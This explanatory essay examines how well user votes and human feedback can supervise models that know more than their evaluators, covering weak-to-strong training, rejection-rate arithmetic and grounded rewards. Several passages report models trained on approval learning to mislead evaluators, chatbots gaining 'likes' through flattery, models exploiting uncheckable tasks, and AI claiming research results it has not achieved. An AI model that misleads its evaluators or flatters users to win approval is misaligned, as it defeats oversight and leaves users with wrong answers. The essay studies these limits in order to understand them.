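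In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those given relevant passages from the document worked faster than those given the whole document, with comparable accuracy. Those given a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they trusted the explanation too much and made more mistakes, especially with long answers.

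The benefits of AI assistance can outweigh the harm from over-reliance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements with an AI assistant that was more accurate than they were on every requirement. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the mistakes they accepted. An assistant that is usually right can therefore improve the average judgement while making its own errors harder to catch. This is risky in training, because reinforcement learning favours whatever errors the evaluators consistently miss.

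In another approach, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each question into smaller parts and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. Compared with the accuracy of people working alone, accuracy was 25 points higher on questions about long stories and 10 points higher on looking up facts, but no higher on the three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about, not whether someone in it was being deceptive.

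### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

All of these methods try to improve the evaluator's judgement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI instead studied whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from an evaluator that makes mistakes. They used a small model in place of the human evaluator.

They trained a weak model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which gave the best accuracy they could expect, or the ceiling. The share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

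$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak model's accuracy}}.$$

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong student scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher exactly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0. Students can do better because they already have much of the relevant knowledge from earlier training, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

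On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the task most like learning from users' votes, which used the data for training ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. For example, if the weak model's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling were 75%, recovering 10% of the gap would mean an accuracy of 61.5%.

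One reason was that students began to copy their teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy on ChatGPT's preference data often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But no method they tried worked in every setting.

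In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days adjusting earlier methods by hand and scored 0.23 on public chat preference data. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran experiments for five days and found a method that scored 0.97, the best result on that data by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code.

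These results came from small models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's preference data, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could be chance. The method estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and replaces those labels with the strong model's own predictions, but on this data the strong model produced no clear predictions to use. The researchers think a better way of getting these predictions might help.

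The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct labels. In practice, a developer whose evaluators can't tell which answers are right would have no such score for choosing between methods.

A good PGR doesn't guarantee that a student has learned what people want, either. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a weaker model's labels for one set of preferences and tested them on others. One student recovered 1,537% of the gap on its own dataset, presumably because the gap was close to zero, and then did slightly worse than its teacher on a similar dataset. Keeping the student's internal representations close to the original ones usually helped, but one student trained this way still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on new preferences.

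### Why a weak model is an imperfect stand-in for a user

A strong model may be less likely to learn a small model's mistakes than a person's. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, perhaps because a small model's errors follow no pattern that a large model has already learned. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably represent human misconceptions and tastes much better than a small model's errors. A student trained on people's votes could easily learn to predict what people will approve of, including answers that agree with them.

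That writing also contains many correct answers by people who knew more than the weak model. Recovering the right answer may therefore have been easier for the students than it would be for a future model on a problem that no person has solved.

These experiments also leave out reinforcement learning. The weak model labels a fixed set of examples, so the student can't learn to write answers that mislead it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' models did learn to mislead their evaluators, and people made more errors as a result. An evaluator who is right 70% of the time on ordinary answers may do much worse on answers from a model trained to win approval.

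The comparison underestimates users in one respect, though. A small model usually knows nothing useful that the large one doesn't, whereas a user knows how many guests are coming, what they eat and whether the sauce separated. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that specific feedback helped even a strong model fix the errors they had planted. But that feedback described each error correctly, so the result applies only to users who have noticed what is wrong.

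## How much a user's verdict can teach a model that knows more than the user

How much a model can learn from users' votes depends on how often users notice its errors and how often they object to correct answers.

### Catching errors and rejecting right answers

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and every user accepts or rejects the answer they get. Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $d$ the chance that a user rejects a wrong answer, and $f$ the chance that a user rejects a right one. The share of answers that users reject is

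$$ed+(1-e)f=f+e(d-f).$$

If $d$ is greater than $f$, a model that makes fewer errors gets fewer rejections, so training on votes favours accuracy. If the two are equal, the rejection rate is $f$ whatever the error rate, so the votes carry no information about accuracy. If $d$ is less than $f$, training on votes rewards errors.

That last case can happen when users share a misconception. Someone who believes antibiotics cure colds may reject a correct answer and accept a wrong one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, warns that evaluators who can't follow a very capable model may give low ratings to correct or insightful answers. In the comparison of GPT-5-mini with people recruited online, the people's majority answer was wrong on about 40% of the questions the model got right. Users who rejected every answer that differed from their own would reject many correct ones. Most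 users probably defer to the chatbot instead, which lowers $f$ but also lowers $d$.

Both numbers vary by subject. Votes can favour accuracy on average and still teach a model the wrong thing about antibiotics.

### Why complaints become less reliable

This example uses invented numbers to compare a weak model whose mistakes are easy to spot with a strong one whose mistakes are subtle. Users reject 5% of right answers from either model.

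| Per 1,000 answers | Weak model ($e$ = 40%, $d$ = 80%) | Strong model ($e$ = 2%, $d$ = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that users reject | 320 | 4 |
| Right answers that users reject | 30 | 49 |
| Share of rejections that mark real errors | 91% | 8% |

Users do catch a smaller share of the strong model's errors, but that isn't the main reason for the drop from 91% to 8%. The ratio of justified to unjustified rejections is

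$$\frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{d}{f}.$$

If users still caught 80% of the strong model's errors, only about 25% of their rejections would mark real errors. The drop is mostly because errors are rare. For the same reason, most positive results from a screening test for a rare disease are false.

A rejection can still help a company find mistakes. Experts who read 1,000 rejected answers from the strong model would find about 75 errors, compared with 20 in 1,000 answers chosen at random. But if the company labelled every rejected answer as wrong, 92% of those labels would be mistaken.

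Training on the votes also becomes less effective. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of a right answer. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the policy gradient moves this parameter in proportion to $e(1-e)(d-f)$. This product is 0.18 for the weak model and about 0.003 for the strong one, roughly 60 times smaller. Even with an evaluator who was always right, the product would be only 0.02 for the strong model, because it makes few mistakes to correct.

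### Telling two good models apart

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model has cut the error rate from 4% to 2%. If the two models' rejection rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, a more exact form of the earlier rule of thumb for A/B tests gives the number of ratings the company needs for each model:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level.

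| Evaluator | Rejections with 4% errors | Rejections with 2% errors | Ratings per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.0% | 2.0% | about 1,100 |
| $d$ = 80%, $f$ = 5% | 8.0% | 6.5% | about 4,700 |
| $d$ = 20%, $f$ = 5% | 5.6% | 5.3% | about 90,000 |

The calculation assumes that ratings are independent, that both models get the same mix of questions, that users who rate answers are like those who don't, and that $d$ and $f$ are the same for both models. If users rate one answer in 100, collecting 90,000 ratings takes 9 million answers, a number ChatGPT could easily reach.

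The last assumption is a bigger problem for large services. With $d$ at 20%, halving the error rate lowers rejections by only 0.3 percentage points. If the new model is also slightly blunter and $f$ rises from 5% to 5.3%, the increase cancels that drop. A model can also seem to improve when it hasn't. If it still makes errors 4% of the time but users catch only 12.5% of them, down from 20%, its rejection rate falls to 5.3%, the same as if it had halved its errors. Training on approval can have this effect, since Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that it led people to accept more wrong answers.

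Collecting more ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. A company would have to measure $d$ and $f$, for example by showing volunteers answers with planted errors. Developers may not do this often. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, most of which didn't even report how often their annotators agreed.

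Side-by-side choices have the same weakness. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split evenly between two answers because they are about equally good or because the difference is hard to notice. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

$$\eta+\beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better it really is, $\beta$ measures how much attention people pay to the difference, and $\eta$ is any habit unrelated to quality, such as favouring the first answer. When attention is low, the number of comparisons needed grows as $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$, so halving people's attention means collecting four times as many.

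Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. Although the majority picks the better answer in every pair, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons scores B above A, because B's large lead over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. More votes at the same rates would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the scores without correcting the order.

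Xing found inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, the website that LMSYS-Chat-1M came from, and chance couldn't explain them. They fit the theory, but voters with different tastes could produce them too.

### Who argues that there is a ceiling

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued that AI can do harder tasks as it improves, but people's ability to evaluate those tasks doesn't improve with it. He expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to start failing once AI's tasks became too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

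In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, write that relying on people to judge an action before they see its consequences usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Their reason is that a model can't discover a better strategy if the evaluator underrates it.

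In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm describe user feedback as a slow way to copy what customers know into a model. They consider the gains small compared with those from new sources of data, though they are also arguing for opening up such sources.

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) proves that, under two conditions, some avoidable error remains however much data the developer collects. The first is that the model's only information about the right answers comes from people. The second is that the model that best fits their judgements isn't the most accurate one. This second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so the theorem is more useful for showing that another source of information, such as running the model's code, would remove the error.

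The paper's experiment on real preference data adds little support. Every reward model in its main comparison, with or without extra signals, picked the preferred answer less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

Votes favour accuracy whenever users are more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one ($d > f$), even if the model knows much more than they do. Votes still favour accuracy in the strong-model example, though very weakly, so calling the ceiling "impenetrable" seems too strong. A true ceiling exists only on questions where $d$ does not exceed $f$.

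Combining many people's judgements can also produce a model that is better than any of those people. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives several reasons, including that averaging removes random mistakes. If $d$ were 20% and $f$ were 5%, and 100 users saw the same answer, about 20 would reject it if it was wrong and about 5 if it was right, so the company could usually tell which it was. But normally only one person reads a chatbot's answer, so the company has to combine votes on similar answers. Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that most users share.

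Another of Cunningham's reasons is specialisation. People mostly write about what they know, so a model trained on their writing can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. This probably applies less to votes, because people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. A nurse checking a drug dose can catch a mistake that a patient would miss, but the company may not know whether a vote came from a nurse or a patient.

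### Matters of taste

Users do know what they want. If "wrong" means "not what I wanted", as when a model suggests a cream sauce for vegan guests, $d$ is close to 100% and $f$ is close to zero, however capable the model is.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: applying the developer's own standards to new cases, providing evidence, or having some authority to decide how the model should behave. A judgement about whether a drug is safe is evidence, and it is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who knows about drugs. Someone with authority over the model's behaviour doesn't need such expertise. Coyne recommends that developers separate questions that call for different roles instead of asking for one overall rating.

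A thumbs-up could mean that the user believed the answer, liked its tone, or was glad to get permission for something they already wanted to do. If the company asked users separately whether the answer was clear and whether it was true, it could give their votes full weight on clarity and much less on truth.

A user's authority over how a chatbot treats them doesn't extend to how it treats everyone else. In Coyne's account, annotators can have some say over how a model treats the public if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to give them that role. People who happen to click a feedback button don't qualify, so their votes are better suited to personalising a chatbot than to deciding, for example, how blunt it should be with everyone.

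For some tasks, human judgement defines success. In Cunningham's example, the meaning of a sentence depends on how people understand it. A model can be more consistent than one reader, but it can't correct a reading that everyone shares.

Even where people have the final say, a capable model may need fewer of their votes. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) that preference data captures subtleties that would be hard to put into written instructions. But he guessed that a shorter document could convey most of what a large dataset contains, because bigger models already learn many ideas about what people find helpful. If so, a company needs few votes to learn that most people like clear answers, though it still has to ask each user about personal details such as their guests.

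Preferences also depend on how a company asks about them. Schulman suggested that annotators who judge one message at a time may favour long answers, because a short answer or a clarifying question looks incomplete next to one that covers every possibility. The same annotator might have preferred the clarifying question in a conversation of their own.

### When checking is easier than answering

People can often judge things they couldn't make. Leike's examples include sport, where spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and smartphones, which are much easier to choose than to build. Training on such judgements can therefore produce work that the evaluators couldn't have done. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but he warns that the comparison may not be fair, since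 it isn't clear that the human writers were trying to meet the raters' standards.

Leike acknowledged that some things in cryptography are easier to do than to check, and doubted that anyone has a good way to evaluate economic policy. A user who asks whether to take a new job can't check the advice just by reading it carefully, either.

Leike hoped that AI could do the intellectual work of evaluation, leaving people to express their preferences. He described a series of levels in which people first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone. With its help, they judge harder tasks and train a better assistant, which helps with still harder tasks. For example, a user who couldn't find a bug in a large program might be able to confirm one if the assistant pointed to the line and gave an input that made the program fail. But it is hard to know when to trust the assistant. Leike worried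 that a model could recognise and exploit tasks that nobody can check.

An assistant that raises false alarms can make it easier to compare models but slightly riskier to trust any one complaint. Suppose it raises the share of wrong answers that users reject, $d$, from 20% to 60%, but also raises the share of correct answers they reject, $f$, from 5% to 20%. Telling a 4% error rate from a 2% one would then take about 41,000 ratings per model instead of 90,000. But for the model with 2% errors, the share of rejections that mark real errors would fall from 8% to 6%. As models make fewer errors, assistants need to become more precise, so it helps if they point to something the user can verify.

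### Learning from what happens afterwards

In the "era of experience" that Silver and Sutton propose, models will learn mainly from the results of their own actions instead of relying on judgements made in advance. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. A program checked every logical step, so nobody had to read the generated proofs.

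A reward is "grounded" if it measures effects in the world. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Users can also provide grounded rewards by reporting whether a cake was tasty or a headache went away. A user who gives a pasta recipe a thumbs-up before cooking it is predicting that the dish will turn out well. If they come back and write that the sauce separated, they are reporting what happened, and the report is useful even if they don't know why.

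Jin and colleagues take up this idea and consider interaction with users central to the era of experience, because AI systems exist to help people. They also expect users' behavior to change as models improve. For example, people may give more written feedback once they know that models learn from it.

Silver and Sutton's proposal still has some of the problems of user ratings. Their list of possible grounded signals includes profit, visits and "likes". Likes are real events, but Meta's experience with hearts shows that a chatbot can earn more of them while becoming less helpful. Silver and Sutton also suggest that users' satisfaction could adjust how a model combines its other rewards. User feedback would then be the top-level goal, and signals such as heart rate would serve it. This requires far fewer ratings, but if flattery makes users more satisfied, the system could learn to give more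 weight to signals that reward flattery.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that Silver and Sutton may well be right about what powerful AI will look like, but he strongly disagrees that they know, even in outline, how to make it follow instructions or care about people. In the comments, Byrnes expects developers to keep correcting obvious cheating in current models. A commenter replies that such fixes can work in every case developers test and still fail in more extreme ones. Grounded rewards could make this worse, because a system that acts in the world has more ways to raise its reward without doing what the user wanted.

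The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees with Silver and Sutton that models need to learn from what happened, but argues that they leave out learning from other people through language, one of the main ways people learn. Methods that train on users' written replies, rather than on ratings alone, depend on that kind of learning.

Both men have started companies based on the idea. Silver's is valued at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton's, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us" (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). The investment doesn't show that the idea works outside games and formal mathematics.

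### What users can still judge in late 2026

Most requests combine things the user can judge, things that events will reveal, and things the user may never find out.

| Request | The user can judge | An outcome can show | The user may never find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding speech | Whether it sounds like them | Whether the guests laughed | Whether another speech would have gone better |
| Web page with a login | Whether it looks right | Whether people can log in | Whether an attacker could get in too |
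| Mathematical proof | Whether they can follow the explanation | Whether a proof checker accepts it | Whether an unchecked step is wrong |
| Pension advice | Whether it fits their plans | How much they have at retirement | Whether other advice would have left them better off |

In frontier mathematics, users' votes on correctness are now almost useless as a training signal. AI systems now solve research problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and hardly any users could find a subtle gap in the proofs. Progress has continued because formal proof checkers can verify a proof without a knowledgeable user. People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, and whether the result is worth having. Users can also say whether an explanation makes sense to them, though they may think they have understood it when they haven't.

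In programming, many users now get working software they couldn't have written and can't review. Running it provides a much better signal than reading it. Suppose only 2% of programs are wrong, and automated tests reject 90% of wrong programs and 1% of right ones. Then about 65% of test failures mark real errors, compared with 8% of user rejections in the earlier example. But for a security flaw that no test covers, the tests' $d$ is zero. Whether users keep the code is also an outcome, though they may keep it because they haven't checked it.

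It is harder to tell how much a user's verdict can teach a model about research tasks. The nine copies of Claude that worked on weak-to-strong training could check their progress against the correct answers, yet one of their best methods made no clear difference on a production model. Good results on the available test were therefore a poor guide to whether the research was useful. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered the question "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A user who rates a model's report of an experiment without being able to rerun it may rate a confident false claim as highly as a real discovery.

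When the user can neither judge an answer nor observe its result, a company can pay someone who knows more to judge it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 talk, Leike described this as one of the two main ways to measure progress, along with observing outcomes. Paying experts works for pensions and most medical questions, where specialists can still catch many mistakes. In subjects where models know more than the specialists too, a company can't get a reliable judge by paying more.

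Ordinary advice may be the largest area where better signals than a user's immediate rating exist but companies rarely collect them. Suppose someone asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. They can't tell whether the answer's legal argument is sound, so a thumbs-up mostly shows that the answer was clear or encouraging. Asking a month later whether the landlord had paid would teach the model more, although many users wouldn't reply and some landlords would have paid anyway.
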